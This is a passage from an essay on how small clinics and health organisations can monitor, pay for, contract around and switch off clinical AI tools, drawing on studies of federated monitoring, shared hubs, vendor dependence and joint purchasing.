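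Agreement with radiologists is also an imperfect measure, since it can rise when radiologists stop checking the tool's findings. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, found a possible example in a simulation at two large trusts in Britain's National Health Service. Four professionals at each site accepted or rejected an AI tool's findings on 180 chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one site and rose at the other, and the researchers thought the rise might reflect growing automation bias. Averaging the two sites would have obscured this difference. With only eight readers, and different professions at each site, the study can't establish the cause.

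The same study tested a way for trusts to pool monitoring without sharing patients' records. The software processed the X-rays at each trust and shared only aggregated results. This avoids many of the legal problems of moving medical data, but a central team that sees only aggregated results cannot investigate an odd one without the site's help. Each site also needs someone to look after the data. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one trust's data too late, so they could report on the tools' inputs and outputs at only one of the two sites. Neither trust was small, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

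Pooling mainly helps hospitals detect problems. It also helps a little with deciding what to do about them, because a comparison with similar hospitals suggests what counts as normal. It doesn't help a hospital that has nobody to read a worrying report.

### What monitoring costs

Published cost figures are scarce. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews the work that continues after a hospital introduces AI for tasks such as documentation and scheduling. It cites an earlier review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which 57% reported operating costs and only 28% reported implementation costs. The monitoring studies it discusses describe who does the work, but none gives a complete cost.

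The available figures suggest that people cost more than software. Three hospitals in Taiwan together paid between $1,871 and $2,464 a month, or less than $30,000 a year, to run a text-generating model that drafts nurses' handover notes. The nurses still had to check and correct every note. *Paying for clinical AI* describes an American academic health system that gave a note-drafting tool to more than 2,400 clinicians with no apparent extra charge per user, but needed a ten-person team for technical work, training and support. Another organisation, which ran AI on its own computers, paid salaries above $100,000 and more than $200,000 for servers.

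Oversight staff can cost a small practice much more per clinician, as combining two of these figures shows. If each member of the ten-person team cost $100,000 a year, the team would cost about $417 a year per clinician. A practice with 24 clinicians that hired one such person would pay nearly $4,200 per clinician. The small practice might need less than one full-time person, but it is hard to hire a data scientist for only a tenth of full-time hours.

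Paying staff to monitor a tool can be worthwhile. At UW Health, a large academic health system in Wisconsin, staff monitor a note-drafting tool through dashboards and weekly reviews. After a template change, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff caught the drop through this monitoring, redesigned the template and retrained users. Wang and Wang caution against expecting a fall of this size elsewhere. But a clinic using the same tool with no one to check the codes might have noticed the problem only when insurers began to reject its bills.

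### Too few specialists

*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the people a health organisation needs to adopt and maintain an AI tool: a project manager, an IT team, analysts who can evaluate the model and watch for drift, a clinician who will promote it among colleagues, and a senior executive with a budget. Some can come from outside the organisation. In a small clinic, one person may have to do several of these jobs.

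North Country Healthcare, a group of 13 small clinics in northern Arizona, shows how easily such a team can lose key members. According to Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’*, its chief information officer and compliance director both left while the group was preparing to test a note-drafting tool. The clinics also had trouble connecting to the internet almost daily. When staff began to write rules for AI, they found that the group's general data rules were in poor order and had to fix those first.

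Lack of expertise also weakens remedies that look cheap. Requiring vendors to disclose how their products work costs a small buyer nothing, but it helps only if the buyer understands the answers. *Executive Insights*, an interview with a leader of a support network for such organisations, quotes one clinic's reaction to a vendor disclosure form: "I don't even know what the answers mean." Buying a monitoring tool also takes expertise. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had assessed the products on sale.

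Legal relief for small organisations saves them some paperwork, but it doesn't supply an analyst.

### Shared services and the Health AI Partnership

The usual proposal is a "hub-and-spoke" network, in which organisations with expertise (the hubs) help those without it (the spokes). A hub might test a model on a clinic's data, set up monitoring, or explain a vendor's figures. Gulamali and colleagues suggest that hubs specialise, for instance in sepsis tools or the problems of remote hospitals, and that a coordinating centre match hubs with clinics.

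A shared hub saves time by doing the common work once. Suppose that learning how a particular model fails takes an analyst 200 hours, and applying the results at one hospital takes another 20. Twenty hospitals working alone would spend 4,400 hours, while a hub serving all of them would spend 600. The saving disappears if every hospital uses a different model, so a hub works best where many of its members use the same one.

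The Health AI Partnership, which has close ties to Duke, launched such a network in 2024 with philanthropic funding. The network supports four community health centres and one community hospital through monthly sessions, office hours and mentors. The sites chose an approved medical device, two note-drafting tools and two products from suppliers of patient-record systems. An independent evaluation was under way in October 2025, but Gulamali and colleagues had no findings to report.

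Early accounts from the sites are mixed. San Ysidro Health, near San Diego, joined the network after an earlier attempt to introduce AI had failed. *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025) quotes one of its executives: "It wasn't the vendor, it was us." By July 2025 it had rules for AI and data, which the executive called imperfect but useful. The clinics also had to work on their own culture and persuade their chief executive, so the progress was not due to the network alone. At North Country, a doctor was grateful to have someone review the clinics' work, but the network could not repair the internet connection or pay for a new records system.

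Five sites are also very few in a country with about 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals. Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, a paper from the Partnership, that the investment AI requires could be beyond most health organisations. Existing associations might spread the help more cheaply. The Iowa Primary Care Association, for example, already provides training, technical help and shared services to 14 health centres, according to CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026).

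Supporters of these networks point to the regional centres that the US government funded from 2010 to help small practices adopt electronic patient records. By 2014, 89% of the practices that took part had adopted at least some of the technology, compared with 58% of those that did not. Practices that sought help may already have been keener to adopt it, so the centres probably caused only part of the difference. More importantly, these figures measure only adoption, and a network for AI could match them while leaving hundreds of clinics with models that nobody monitors. Gulamali and colleagues recognise this danger and want evaluations to measure safe and effective use.

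A closer precedent for monitoring comes from outside AI. *Learning Health System Implementation* describes a hub at Ohio State University that helps ten primary care sites treat high blood pressure. Every two weeks the hub extracts data from patient records. It plots the results on control charts and coaches the sites on what to change. In the first 18 months, the share of patients with controlled blood pressure rose from 72.9% to 79.1%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and results varied by site, but it suggests that a central team can do the measuring for small clinics, provided that it also helps them respond.

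Public money is available, at least in the United States, where states are using part of a $50 billion federal rural health fund to expand AI. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that it is unclear how well the states will track the results. According to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026), the health sector has asked for help evaluating AI as well as adopting it. A state could require every grant for an AI tool to include the cost of checking it, which would be much easier than finding the money afterwards.

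Gulamali and colleagues also argue that support should come before regulation, because a law requiring every hospital to test its models locally would force hospitals without the means to do so to go without AI. That is a real drawback, but so is using a model that nobody has tested on local patients. Letting hubs do the required testing would avoid much of this conflict, as long as the hubs exist before the deadline.

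Shared services help smaller deployers notice problems. They also help more than registries do with deciding how to respond, because an experienced analyst can explain whether a change is alarming. They help least with carrying out the decision. A distant hub can advise a clinic to stop using a model, but someone there has to know how, and the product has to allow it.

### Dependence on vendors

A small deployer often cannot see what its vendor's product is doing. It may have no access to the logs, and the vendor may update the model without notice. The vendor may also control many of the settings that could restrict the product, and may supply the patient records system on which everything else depends. Mark Sendak, a co-leader of the Health AI Partnership, told Fierce Healthcare that some records systems restrict which AI products a clinic can connect, and called this a form of lock-in.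 North Country had little control even over its records system. It learned that the version it used was losing support in North America.

Vendors have limited reasons to change this. A participant in NIST's workshops said vendors need customers to want monitoring features, because otherwise nobody will pay extra for them. Gulamali and colleagues note that once a tool is in use, legal liability often falls on clinicians and their organisations. A vendor may therefore lose less from a fault than the clinic does.

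A contract can give a smaller deployer some of what it lacks. Wang and Wang recommend that contracts specify who is responsible for exporting data, keeping the work going and cooperating during a withdrawal. The table adds terms that apply before a withdrawal.

| Contract term | Why a small deployer needs it | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of logs and scores, kept until outcomes are known | To compare predictions with what happened | Seeing |
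| Notice before each update, with test results | To know when to check again | Seeing |
| Prompt notice of faults found at other customers | To learn of failures it has too few cases to detect | Seeing |
| Agreed measures and limits, with definitions | To avoid arguing about what counts as a fault | Deciding |
| A named contact who can explain results, at any hour | To replace the specialist it does not employ | Deciding |
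| A threshold and an off switch that its own staff control | To restrict the product without waiting for the help desk | Acting |
| No charges or penalties while it suspends use for safety | To remove a financial reason to keep going | Acting |
| Export of data and paid help with the change to another system | To leave a product that no longer works | Acting |

If a small clinic could obtain only a few of these, the fault notice and the off switch would probably be the most useful, because neither requires a data scientist. Logs are useful only to an organisation that can analyse them or pass them to a hub. The clinic should also check what it is giving away, because *Paying for clinical AI* warns that a low price may come with a right for the vendor to use patients' data commercially.

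A vendor can promise to keep the previous version available, but if the whole service fails, the clinic needs people who can do the work by hand, and a contract can't provide them. A hospital that has cut its staff because of the software may have to hire temporary workers or see fewer patients, and it should know which before it signs the contract.

### Buying together

A vendor has little reason to rewrite its contract for one clinic. If it has 500 equal-sized customers, a single clinic provides 0.2% of its revenue, but 100 clinics that negotiate together provide 20%. The clinics can also share the cost of a lawyer and of a specialist who understands the vendor's answers.

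Local governments have begun to cooperate in this way. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that the city of San José started, publishes template contract terms and a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete. A template is cheaper than joint purchasing and saves a small town from writing its own questions. But the town still negotiates alone, and a vendor can refuse the terms. Templates become powerful when enough buyers insist on them that a vendor would lose a large part of its market by refusing.

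Buying together has drawbacks. A group takes longer to agree than a single buyer, and its standard terms may suit an average member better than an unusual one. If all 100 clinics choose the same product, a single fault can disrupt all of them on the same day, although the shared product also makes the fault easier to detect if the clinics share their results.

Joint purchasing is the most promising way to improve small deployers' capacity to act, because it is the only remedy that gives them enough influence to obtain an off switch or a right to suspend use. They have that influence only at purchase or renewal, so a town with four years left on its contract will have to wait or persuade the vendor to make a change voluntarily.

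### Should vendors do the monitoring?

The other approach is to make vendors responsible for more of the monitoring, by contract or by law, as the EU's AI Act does for developers of high-risk systems. This makes economic sense because the vendor already understands the product, can compare hundreds of customers, and can fix a shared fault for all of them at once. Having only 50 cases is much less of a problem for a small clinic if the vendor is monitoring 50,000 across its customers.

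But a vendor that finds a fault in its own product has a reason to keep quiet, because announcing it may reduce sales and give customers evidence for a lawsuit. A vendor can also present its product favourably without lying, by choosing a flattering definition of success, as the dispute over Epic's first sepsis model suggests. Vendors can influence published evidence too. Employees of the vendor co-wrote UW Health's account of its monitoring, although the account reported no funding from the company.

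A vendor has reasons not to disclose faults, so a clinic that hears of one from its vendor should normally act on it. A quarterly report that everything is fine is much weaker evidence than such a warning. The clinic can make the report stronger evidence by insisting on definitions that the vendor cannot change later, and by having a registry or hub check a sample of the raw results.

It is probably best for the vendor to do the routine measurement and for someone without a stake in the product to check it. The deployer should keep the decision to stop using the system. A vendor can't see the harm to patients as clearly as the clinic can, and it earns nothing from a system that is switched off. The law can help by penalising vendors that learn of a serious fault and fail to tell their customers promptly.

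### The advantages of being small

Large organisations do not necessarily oversee their systems well. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports, based on interviews, that most of the institutions or research groups covered used ad hoc methods to monitor their models. An informatics chief at a major academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that staff had begun by checking each model once a year. A small clinic could also carry out yearly checks.

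Large organisations also have more to watch. If each model has a 2% chance of developing a fault in a given month, and the faults are independent, a hospital with 40 models has a 55% chance of at least one new fault that month, compared with 4% for a clinic with two models. The hospital's models may also depend on each other's outputs, so switching one off can disrupt several departments.

A short chain of command makes it faster to decide and act. If a note-drafting tool starts adding made-up symptoms, the head of a six-doctor practice can hear about it at lunch and tell everyone to stop using it that afternoon. A large hospital may have to call a committee, and may also have announced the tool to investors or the press, or signed a contract for thousands of users.

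It is easiest to stop using a system when people can return to something that still works. Wang and Wang describe an information chatbot that a government hospital in Southeast Asia launched in December 2023. Few staff used it, and it duplicated other systems. After a cost-benefit review, the hospital closed it in February 2025 and moved users to its existing systems. This was a large hospital, so size alone does not decide whether an organisation can stop using a system. By contrast, a survey of British hospitals that had lost an AI tool for reading chest X-rays found that the withdrawal created extra work, though only 21% of those asked replied.

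A small deployer's advantages are also fragile. A short chain of command may consist of one person, who can resign, as two senior managers at North Country did, or be on holiday. Small clinics may face less pressure from investors, but a clinic that fears losing its only doctor may hesitate to take away a tool the doctor likes. North Country wanted a note-drafting tool partly because it struggles to attract and keep doctors in remote places.

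Switching off an official tool may not end the use of AI. Before North Country chose a product, many of its clinicians were using free ones, including ChatGPT. If it banned the approved tool because of a fault, some clinicians might go back to services it can't monitor. A clinic that halts a tool therefore has to tell staff what to use instead and make sure they can tolerate the alternative.

On balance, small deployers are clearly worse than large ones at detecting faults, but often better at deciding what to do about them. Their ability to act depends mostly on the product and on what they can use in its place. Outside help should therefore focus on detecting and explaining faults, and leave the power to stop the system with the clinic or town council, which can use it quickly. A small deployer can protect that power by refusing products it cannot switch off, and by having staff work without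 the system for a day every few months so that they remember how.
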